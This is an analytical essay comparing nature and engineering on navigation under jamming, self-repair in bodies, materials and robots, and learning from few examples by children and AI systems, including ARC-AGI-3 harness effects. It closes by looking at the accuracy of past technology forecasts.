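In April 2024 the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month after interference with satellite signals forced two of its aircraft to turn back. The aircraft could still navigate, but the usual approach to the airport required GPS. Flights resumed once the airport had added a ground-based system that allowed aircraft to approach without it.

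Interference can disrupt animal navigation too. In 2014, researchers in Oldenburg, Germany, reported that robins kept in wooden huts on the university campus could not use their magnetic compass until the huts were shielded from the city's radio noise. However, a robin can still navigate by the sun and stars, while a jammer blocks satellite positioning on every phone nearby.

### Whether the satellites should count

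Whether engineering or evolution wins depends on what counts as part of the navigation system. If only the receiver counts, and not the satellites, engineering wins on accuracy, weight and power, since a receiver weighing a few grams is far more accurate than any animal over long distances. If the navigator may use only what it carries and what nature provides, an ant or a godwit travels much further for its weight than any machine, although machines can still have more accurate path integration.

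The ant depends on the sun and the polarised light of the sky, much as a GPS receiver depends on satellites. But somebody has to pay for the satellites, while the sun would shine anyway, so admirers of nature might still say that the second boundary is the fair one. Operating GPS cost the US government about $750 million a year, according to a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Global Positioning System*.

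A defender of design can reply that building shared infrastructure is itself one of design's biggest achievements. This seems right when the question is what engineers can accomplish, and the satellites then belong in the comparison. Evolution has produced shared structures such as nest hills, but nothing that guides every species on the planet at once.

If a billion people use GPS, it costs 75 cents per user per year to operate. The roughly 50 tonnes of satellites in orbit come to about a twentieth of a gram per user, which adds almost nothing to the weight of a phone.

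The reply is weaker if the question is whether engineers can build something that does what an ant does. A twentieth of a gram of satellite can't be launched on its own, and even a single user needs nearly the whole system. Mars has no GPS, which is why IEEE Spectrum suggests that the ant's methods could suit small, cheap robots exploring other planets.

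## Self-repair: healing bodies and self-healing machines

With nobody to mend it, an injured wild animal has to heal, cope with the damage or die. Most machines have owners and mechanics to repair them, and few can fix even a scratch themselves. Self-repair is therefore one of the strongest examples for people who think nature builds better than engineers do. But they usually cite salamanders, which can regrow lost limbs, rather than the human heart, which replaces very little of the muscle it loses.

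### How bodies repair themselves

Much of the body's repair happens without any injury, because the body constantly replaces its cells. Estimates of how many it replaces each day vary widely. *There are only four basic modes of cell death* gives 60 to 86 billion, while *Incomplete Healing as a Cause of Aging* gives 10 billion for apoptosis, the orderly process by which cells destroy themselves. Both figures look low if red blood cells are included. An adult has about 25 trillion, each lasting about 120 days, so the body must make about 208 billion a day. *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis* attributes 65% of all cell turnover to red blood cells, which implies a total of about 320 billion a day.

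Tissues differ greatly in how fast they renew themselves. *A comparison of epigenetic mitotic-like clocks for cancer risk prediction* gives an average renewal time of about 5.5 days for the stomach lining. Skin takes 21 days in a teenager, 35 in an adult under 50 and up to 90 by the age of 80. Fat takes about ten years.

Injury sets off a faster response, which Blaiszik, Kramer and colleagues (2010) divide into three stages in *Self-Healing Polymers and Composites*. The blood clots and the tissue becomes inflamed immediately, then cells multiply and fill the gap over several days, and finally the body reorganizes the new material over months.

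Bone goes through a similar cycle even when it is healthy. Cells called osteoclasts dissolve small pockets of old bone, and cells called osteoblasts fill them with new bone over the following months. This replaces roughly a tenth of an adult's skeleton each year and thickens bone where loads are heavy. A broken bone usually heals within a few months, with little or no scar.

Some animals can regrow whole body parts. When an axolotl, a Mexican salamander, loses a leg, a clot seals the wound and a special layer of skin covers it within a day. Nerves grow into this layer, and cells in the stump then multiply to form a bud called a blastema, which grows into a new leg. If researchers destroy the leg's nerves beforehand, no blastema forms.

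Planarians, flatworms about a centimetre long, can regrow a whole body, including the head and brain, from a small piece in a week or two. The biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan reported in 1898 that a piece 1/279th the size of the worm was enough. Stem cells throughout the worm's body make this possible by turning into any type of cell it needs.

### Where healing falls short

Human skin closes a deep wound with scar tissue, which has no hair or sweat glands and reaches only about 80% of the strength of the original skin after about three months. Fast scarring may have been a good trade-off for animals at risk of bleeding and infection, but biologists haven't settled why mammals regrow so much less than salamanders do.

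The heart and spinal cord do much worse. Adults replace at most about 1% of their heart muscle cells a year, so when a heart attack kills a billion of them, the heart fills the gap with scar that cannot contract. Severed nerve fibres in the spinal cord hardly regrow, and people with a cut spinal cord usually stay paralysed below the injury. As for limbs, *Common themes in tetrapod appendage regeneration* notes that mice and humans can regrow only the ends of their digits, and doctors have documented this in humans only up to the age of 13.

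Even the animals that regenerate best have limits. In *Identification of regenerative roadblocks via repeat deployment of limb regeneration in axolotls*, Bryant, Sousounis and colleagues (2017) repeatedly cut off young axolotls' front legs at the same place, waiting about 13 weeks each time for them to regrow. All 32 legs grew back after the first amputation. After the fifth, only 25% regrew far enough to have digits, and more than half grew nothing.

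The failed stumps were full of scar tissue. Legs did better when the researchers made each cut a little further down, through tissue not cut before, which suggests that damage builds up at the wound itself. *Finding Solutions for Fibrosis* reports a similar limit in zebrafish, which can normally repair their hearts but not after six injuries.

Five amputations at one spot is far more than most wild axolotls would ever face, so the experiment is better evidence of how regeneration works than of how useful it is. Other animals did better in similar tests. Bryant and colleagues mention newts that regrew the lens of an eye 18 times in 16 years, and planarians and hydras (tiny freshwater animals) that showed no sign of failing after many injuries.

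A writer who praises natural healing can cite newts for regenerating eyes, zebrafish for hearts and planarians for heads. No animal is best at all of these, and humans can do almost none of them.

### Materials that heal themselves

In 2001 Scott White's team at the University of Illinois reported a plastic that could heal its own cracks. The team mixed in tiny capsules of a liquid called dicyclopentadiene and grains of a catalyst. A spreading crack breaks the capsules, and the liquid flows into the gap and hardens on contact with the catalyst, gluing the two faces together. After two days the plastic had recovered up to 75% of its toughness, or resistance to cracking.

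Materials Today (2003) reports that 90% was common by then. White didn't think reaching 100% was the most important goal at the time, because the next crack would probably open somewhere else. But each capsule can break only once, so this method can't heal the same spot twice.

Other designs can heal repeatedly. Some materials contain channels that can deliver more liquid after a break, much as blood vessels do. LIMSWiki's *Self-healing material* describes one that healed several times but recovered only part of its toughness, and hardened liquid eventually blocks the channels. Another approach uses a plastic that melts when heated, flows into the crack and sets again as it cools.

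The best result so far comes from this last approach. In *Self-healing for the long haul*, Turicek, Phillips and colleagues (2026) worked with glass fibre in epoxy, a type of material used in aircraft and wind turbines. Its layers can peel apart inside, where inspectors can't see the damage. The team printed a meltable plastic between the layers and added thin electric heaters. A machine then pulled the layers apart to make a 50 mm crack, heated the sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes and let it cool for 30. It repeated this 1,000 times in about 40 days.

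| Heal | Toughness compared with ordinary composite | Toughness compared with the same material before it cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 175% | 57% |
| 7th (the best) | 230% | 74% |
| 100th | 180% | 58% |
| 505th | 100% | 32% |
| 1,000th | 60% | 19% |

The two columns differ because the added plastic made the new material about three times as tough as ordinary composite even before it was damaged. The team reports the higher percentages, which compare the healed material with ordinary composite. That comparison is reasonable for an engineer who would otherwise use ordinary composite, but it doesn't show that the material healed to better than new. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, compares the healed material with its own undamaged state, as a doctor would.

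At one heal every three months, 505 heals would take about 126 years, and the team concludes that peeling layers need no longer be a concern. That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which packed the heals into 40 days and so couldn't test the effects of decades of sunlight, moisture and vibration. The experiment also tested only one kind of damage, and the team acknowledges that broken fibres need more study. The lead researcher, Jason Patrick, is president of a company that licenses the patent.

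Healing also has to be triggered, so a finished structure would need sensors to detect a crack and a power supply to heat the material. Scaled up from the sample, heating would take roughly 3.4 kilowatts per square metre, so an aircraft would probably heal one panel at a time while parked.

Concrete heals a little on its own. When water enters a very fine crack, leftover cement reacts with it and limestone forms in the gap. Researchers at Delft University of Technology improved on this by adding clay pellets that contain dormant bacteria and their food. Water activates the bacteria, which produce more limestone. In 2011 the team reported that this sealed cracks up to 0.46 mm wide after 100 days in water, compared with 0.18 mm in ordinary concrete. Limestone adds little strength, so the main benefit is keeping water away from the steel inside.

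Some of these materials are on the market. ASEE Prism (2014) reports that a company founded on White's research had more than 60 customers for its coatings, including oil and gas companies. The coatings plug microscopic cracks before the metal beneath can rust.

### Robots that cope with damage

A damaged robot can sometimes keep working without being repaired, as a three-legged dog does. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that can find a new walk after damage. Beforehand, a computer simulated millions of ways of walking and kept about 13,000 good ones that used the legs differently. When damage slows the robot down, it tries the walk with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually goes. It then updates the predictions for that walk and similar ones, and repeats this until a walk reaches at least 90% of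 the highest speed still predicted for any walk.

The robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. Undamaged, it walked at 0.32 metres per second. It reached 0.24 (75% of its original speed) with one leg cut to half its length and 0.17 (53%) with two legs missing. A standard hand-designed walk fell to about 0.04 with the same damage.

More recent systems adapt in seconds. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network on about 100,000 simulated robots with different bodies. When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the robot was walking on its other three legs within two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it learned to walk on the stumps after seven or eight seconds, although a figure caption gives the time as tens of seconds. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rate for damaged real robots.

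A robot far from help also has to start each new attempt wherever the last one left it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) tested this in simulation on 108 tasks and reports better final gaits after lost legs, fractures and locked joints. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) tries to avoid trial and error by giving a model a description of the damage, though a person or sensor has to supply it. The model predicted damaged robots' motion more accurately than another model given ten minutes of extra training on the same damage.

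Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, came closer to physical repair. Their robots consist of magnetic bars that can lengthen, shorten and join together. One robot made of seven bars dropped a bar with a dead battery, picked up a new one and moved off with it in about six minutes. A person controlled it from a keyboard, and it needed a slope to pick up the new bar. In another test, robots fell off a 30 cm ledge and had to reassemble themselves, but several attempts failed.

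The table compares the main examples.

| System | Damage | Recovery | Repeats | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human skin | Deep cut | About 80% of strength | No fixed limit | About 3 months |
| Axolotl | Whole leg | Complete leg at first | 25% regrew digits after the fifth cut | About 13 weeks |
| Planarian | Most of the body | Whole animal | No limit found | 1–2 weeks |
| Plastic with capsules (2001) | Crack | Up to 75% of toughness | Once per spot | 2 days |
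| Concrete with bacteria | Crack up to 0.46 mm wide | Mainly a watertight seal | Few, as the food runs out | Up to 100 days |
| Heated composite (2026) | 50 mm crack between layers | 74% of original toughness at best, 19% at the end | 1,000 | About 1 hour |
| Six-legged robot | Up to two missing legs | 53–75% of speed | Not tested on one robot | About 1 minute |
| Robot made of bars | One dead bar | Full function | Shown once | About 6 minutes |

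Machines can heal quickly, and the heated composite can heal many times, but organisms can repair far more damage and far more kinds of it. A single human body can close a cut, knit a bone and replace lost blood using ordinary food, whereas each machine in the table repairs one kind of damage, with energy or parts that people supplied.

### Spare parts, redundancy and scheduled maintenance

Engineers mostly deal with damage by making parts that wear slowly, fitting spares, and having people inspect machines and replace worn parts, rather than by building machines that repair themselves.

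Installing duplicates of a part can greatly reduce the risk that all of them fail. If three pumps each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. The calculation doesn't apply when one cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop all three.

Inspections work on a similar principle. Suppose a crack takes 8,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to a dangerous one. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them two chances to find it. If they miss 10% of such cracks each time, they miss about 1% both times.

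This takes a lot of work. Turicek and colleagues describe the usual schedule for airliners, with light checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, major checks every 20 to 24 months, and a near-complete overhaul every 6 to 12 years. A major check can ground an aircraft for up to four weeks and take 6,000 hours of labour, so these checks alone could add up to about 80,000 hours over 25 years.

As a result, airliners typically last 20 to 30 years, and some DC-3s, a model that first flew in 1935, are still flying because people keep replacing their parts. The body also relies on replacement, but it does its own maintenance. A red blood cell, for example, has no nucleus and can do little to repair itself, so the body discards it after about four months and makes another.

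Durable parts can also make repair unnecessary. A human heart valve opens and closes about three billion times in 80 years. Surgeons can replace a faulty one with treated pig or cow tissue, which has no living cells to maintain it and often wears out within 10 to 20 years. Mechanical valves made of carbon don't heal either, but they usually outlast the patient. However, the patient has to take blood-thinning drugs for life.

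### Whether the contest is fair

A defender of design can object that self-repair was never the engineers' goal. If a mechanic can replace a part cheaply, a part that heals itself only adds cost and weight. Suppose self-healing could handle three of the ten repairs a machine needs in its lifetime. It would be worth at most $300 per machine if each repair visit costs $100, but up to $3 million if each costs $1 million. An expert quoted by Flight Safety Australia lists weight, complexity, maintenance rules and regulatory approval as obstacles to using self-healing materials in aircraft.

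The objection is right about most everyday machines, such as toasters, which it would be unfair to mark down for failing to heal. But people can use it to excuse almost any defeat if they raise it only after engineers have lost. To apply it fairly, we should check whether engineers had tried. Here they had, since Turicek and colleagues write that reliable, repeatable healing in these composites had been a formidable challenge for 25 years. And if the objection excludes self-repair, it also excludes rockets, because no animal ever needed one.

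Self-repair matters most where nobody can reach the machine. Cully and colleagues mention distant planets and deep oceans. More everyday examples are the inside of a concrete wall and a patient's chest.

Spacecraft are the clearest example, and engineers have kept some working far longer than planned without self-healing materials. NASA's two Voyager probes left Earth in 1977 on a mission of about five years and were still sending data in 2025. When a memory chip failed on Voyager 1 in 2023, engineers moved the affected software to other parts of the memory. The Mars rover Spirit, which NASA designed to last 90 Martian days, lost the use of one wheel in 2006, so its controllers drove it backwards, dragging the wheel. Spirit kept working until 2010.

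These are famous survivors, however. Lists of durable spacecraft rarely include Mars Observer, which stopped communicating in 1993 shortly before reaching Mars. The main antenna of the Galileo probe to Jupiter never opened properly, and nobody could reach it to free it, so the probe had to send its data through a much slower antenna.

In both successful rescues, people on Earth found the fault and worked out the remedy. Counting those people as part of the machine makes engineers look strong even in space, much as counting the satellites does in navigation. Without them, engineers have robots that learn to limp and materials that can mend certain cracks. Turicek and colleagues say nobody has yet shown their material healing in flight under real loads.

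## Learning from few examples: children and machine learning systems

The six-legged robot that found a new way to walk after losing a leg needed only about eight trials, but a computer had already simulated millions of ways of walking for it. Whether the robot learned quickly depends on whether the simulations count. The same question comes up when people compare children with machine learning systems, programs that improve by adjusting themselves to examples.

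Sample efficiency is the performance a learner reaches per example seen. If a child can pick out giraffes nine times in ten after seeing two pictures of them, and a program needs 2,000 pictures to do as well, the child is 1,000 times as sample-efficient on that task. The measure leaves out time and money, and the result depends on what counts as an example.

### Learning a character from one example

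In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published an experiment in *Science* that tested whether people and programs could learn a handwritten character from a single example. They used characters from 50 writing systems, many of them unfamiliar to the participants.

*AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes the test design. The programs trained on 30 alphabets and were tested on ten others. In each trial, the learner saw one new character and had to find the same character, drawn by a different person, among 20 from its alphabet. There were 400 trials, and random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

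*The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report on the experiment, gives error rates of 4.5% for people, 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network, and 3.3% for the team's own program, Bayesian Program Learning.

The program treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it, which specify the strokes and how they join. Given an example, it searches for the instructions that most probably produced it, drawing on what it learned about pen strokes from the 30 alphabets. It then picks the character c with the highest value of

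P(test image | example image of c)

which is the probability that someone drawing c again would produce the test image. The program could also draw new versions of a character it had seen once. Human judges typically couldn't tell its drawings from people's, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports.

The program's narrow lead over people doesn't mean much. The difference between 3.3% and 4.5% is about five answers in 400, and the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) points out that the program also learned from recordings of people's pen strokes. The participants, though, had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

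For several years, the standard view was that ordinary neural networks needed far more examples than people did. Researchers improved the networks, but *The Omniglot challenge* reports that most of them also changed the test. Some added extra training characters, and others drew the 20 choices from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. The original claim was out of date by 2021, when *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* reported a neural network that beat the human score without artificially enlarging the training set.

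### Words heard and words read

A common estimate is that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child hears 10 to 35 million by age five and 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A model trained on one trillion words has read roughly 29,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

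The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that words are a small part of what a child takes in. He estimates that about 10¹⁴ bytes have reached a child's brain through the eyes by age four, about as much as the text that trains the largest models. If data is counted in bytes, the child's advantage in sample efficiency disappears. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

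The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, a little more than the highest estimate of how many words a twelve-year-old has encountered.

Even these collections differ from what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round was "developmentally plausible", a category that includes transcribed speech, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The contest also used only English at first, but children learn whatever language they grow up with, so *BabyBabelLM* assembled similar collections for 45 languages.

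The main grammar test uses pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. People agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. The winner of the 2023 round, trained on 100 million words, scored about 85%, roughly the same as Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) also reports that feeding a model simple text before difficult text, as a parent might, mostly didn't help.

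The best entry in the 2024 round combined two standard training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. The organisers also found that entries that used more computation did better, although every entry in a track had the same word limit. One way to use more computation is to train on the same text many times. A child usually hears a sentence once, but if a model is trained on 100 million words a hundred times, its training includes either 100 million examples or ten billion, depending on whether repeats count.

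These results weaken the claim that machines need trillions of words to learn grammar. They provide much less evidence about a five-year-old's other language skills. A model can pass the grammar test without being able to hold a conversation, and Llama 2 did better than the small winning model on tasks that required understanding a text.

### Games without instructions

The best-known recent test of learning from little experience is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 video games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win.

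The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a machine takes a, its score for that level is

(h/a)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A machine that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total. The organisers stop a machine once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, which has little effect on its score because it could get at most 4% by then.

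The organisers say that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone solves them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level. They tested 414 candidates to arrive at the 135.

The baseline for each level is the middle result among the players who completed it. A forum commenter, momom2, called this "basically p-hacking" (the organisers choosing a measure to get the result they wanted), because players who fail don't lower the human score. If four of ten players finished a game at exactly the baseline and the other six got nowhere, the average across all ten would be 40%, but the benchmark's human score would still be 100%. This method is reasonable for showing what people can do, but it overstates how well a typical person does.

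The games also favour people by design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the project, describes the benchmark as meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". That makes sense for finding out what machines still lack, but it excludes any game that machines learn easily and people find baffling, so the set can't show how often people learn faster than machines.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

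In March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The table shows what happened next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Organisers' standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Organisers' standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Organisers' standard | Public | 13.3% |
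| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | Public | 99.0% (not verified) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Organisers' standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Anyone can study the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models, and another 55 are for the organisers' competition.

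The setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the model the screen and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this had held its model back. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its moves but not its reasons for them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

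OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and compressed old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter does the same for GPT-6 Astra. The extra memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", but at most 62.7% without the adapter.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them play under the same conditions. The adapter is better for comparing a machine with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness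 alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain for two months.

A harness can also help by fitting particular games. The organisers found that one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The Schema result has a different problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rerun every game on which the first scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two attempts inflates any player's score. Someone with an even chance of winning a game has a 75% chance of winning at least once in two tries.

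Astra's 99.9% is the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort, but the lowest was 96.7%, so picking the best makes little difference. At its highest effort, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Because the baseline leaves out players who failed, a typical person would probably have done even worse by comparison.

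By October, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, were treating the public games as nearly solved for models with good harnesses. But limits on computing still matter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a November paper, separates the commercial models from entries to the organisers' competition, which must run offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours. The claim that machines have solved ARC-AGI-3 is therefore true of a few very large models, but nobody has shown it for small ones.

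### Whether evolution counts as training

Children don't start from nothing either. Evolution has shaped nervous systems for more than 500 million years, which helps explain why a foal can walk within hours of birth. On this view, a fair count of a child's examples would include what its ancestors went through, and the child's own learning would be closer to the last stage of a language model's training than to the whole of it.

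The usual reply is that a genome can't hold much information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possible values and so two bits, which makes about 775 megabytes. A network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 2,600 times as much. The brain also has something like 100 trillion connections between its cells, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome can't list the strength of each connection, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

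The reply does rule out the idea that children are born with something like the contents of a trained network, such as a knowledge of English. But a small amount of inborn information about how to learn can make many examples unnecessary. Image-recognition networks, for instance, improved greatly when engineers built in the assumption that a shape is the same wherever it appears in a picture. That takes a few lines of code, and without it a network would have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture.

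Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The network's design took account of the grids' two-dimensional layout. After a little more than four hours of training on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public test puzzles. Its 75 million parameters, at two bytes each, take up 150 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the genome. It scored only 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and it can do nothing except these puzzles. Still, the genome has room for the kind of built-in structure that made this network efficient.

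Whether evolution's contribution should count depends on the question. Someone choosing between a person and a program for a new job cares only how quickly each will learn it from now on. Someone comparing evolution and engineering as ways to produce a learner has to count evolution's contribution, and should then also count the decades of research behind the program.

### Training from scratch and learning something new

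Many comparisons go wrong because they compare how a person learns a new task with all of a machine's training. In 2015 a program from the AI company DeepMind learned dozens of Atari video games, practising each for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours per game. The tester looks more than 400 times as efficient per hour of play, but the program began each game with random settings, and the tester was an adult who already knew what a ball and a wall were.

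Adults also bring prior knowledge to ARC-AGI-3. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 37 of 144 successful runs (26%), players compared something in the game to something outside it. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. Language models made similar comparisons in 22% of their successful runs.

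| Kind of learning | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Language, from scratch | Talk fluently by five after 10–35 million words | Trillions of words for a fluent chatbot; 100 million for a near-human score on one grammar test |
| A new character, after earlier learning | 4.5% errors | 3.3% errors for a special-purpose program in 2015 |
| A new game, after earlier learning | Baseline set by players who finished | About half as many actions for GPT-6 Astra |

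People still need far less data than machines to learn language from scratch, at least when the data is counted in words. The best machines now match or beat people on these tests of learning something new after earlier training.

It is harder to establish how new the games were to the machine. ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models were trained heavily on puzzles like those of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, perhaps on millions of generated ones. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to prevent such training, but only a developer knows what its model was trained on. A model that had played thousands of similar games would have needed few examples of each new one because of that practice, as an experienced gamer does.

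### How quickly an example can date

In March 2026 a writer could truthfully say that people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game and that no general-purpose model scored even 1%. This would have been an excellent example of nature outperforming design, but by September the benchmark was an example of the opposite. The change also surprised the organiser, ARC Prize, which writes that before the launch it had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, even once machines could finish the games.

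The date of a comparison is therefore a source of bias, and it affects the two sides unequally. Engineers rarely lose an ability once they have it, though supersonic airliners are an exception, so old examples of design's lead tend to stay true, while old examples of nature's lead can become false as machines improve. If machines overtook people on half of the remaining examples every two years, three-quarters of a list compiled four years ago would now be wrong, even if every entry was right at the time. The examples that remain, such as robots' difficulty in handling objects, still matter because some of nature's leads may last for decades.

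Benchmarks also distort the comparison because their makers replace them when machines catch up. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later, and ARC Prize is already considering what to test next. If the next test follows the same principle, people will start out ahead on it. A writer will therefore nearly always find people ahead by citing only the newest benchmark, and will always find that machines caught up by citing only retired ones.

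## Engineering goals that were promised and did not arrive

When machines overtake people on a benchmark, the old scores remain published. An engineering goal that nobody reaches usually leaves much less evidence, perhaps only a bankrupt company or a cancelled budget line. Some goals never officially fail, because experts keep postponing the predicted date.

Including famous failures doesn't remove the selection bias, because people remember failures with vivid promises, such as flying cars, and forget duller ones. If a writer listed ten famous failures and ten famous successes, engineers would seem to succeed half the time, but only because the writer chose ten of each.

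Lists of predictions published in advance are more useful than examples chosen in hindsight, because the forecasters couldn't have known which failures to leave out. The lists still favour whatever seemed likely or exciting at the time, so they sample people's ambitions rather than all problems.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least the second-highest grade. About 45% met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016),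 in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean probabilities between 17% and 83%. If so, they gave each of the main hundred a better than 83% chance, and at least 83 should have come true. He adds that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that Kahn and Wiener denied they were trying to predict the future.

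Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggests that steady trends, such as the falling cost of computing, made this field easier to predict. Cheaper components let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

The economist John Kay reached a similar view before Albright's study, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. He suggests that the exceptional progress in electronics may have misled people about how fast everything else was changing. A list of engineers' victories that relies on computers therefore takes its examples from their best field.

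The four best forecasts in Albright's study were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst were about using nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and about defending inexpensively against ballistic missiles. The other two were about human hibernation, for hours or days in one forecast and for months or years in the other, whereas ground squirrels hibernate for months every winter.

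### How the scoring changes the record

The futurist Andy Hines wondered why the panel's figure was so much lower than those he had seen for other futurists, so he graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself and tried to be strict. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close. Counting the near misses would raise his figure to 74%.

Counting partly realised forecasts makes an even bigger difference in Japan, which has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. Respondents answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that panels judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have been wholly or partly realised. *Study about the realization rate of the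 Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, separates full from partial realisation. About 20 years after each survey, 28% of the topics from the first had been fully realised, compared with 10% of those from the fifth.

More topics are fully realised as time passes, but Yokoo reports that the share not even partly realised, 30%, does not shrink. One of these unrealised goals is a way to stop cancer from spreading. Its predicted date has moved later with each survey, and the ninth survey's forecast was a drug by 2023 and general use by 2032.

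A missed forecast isn't always a failure of engineering. Panels blamed technical difficulty for more than 75% of the unrealised medical topics, but cost was a major obstacle in energy and transport. For around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, they said another technology had emerged instead. Kay cites automated grocery stores, which he says were feasible but unwanted.

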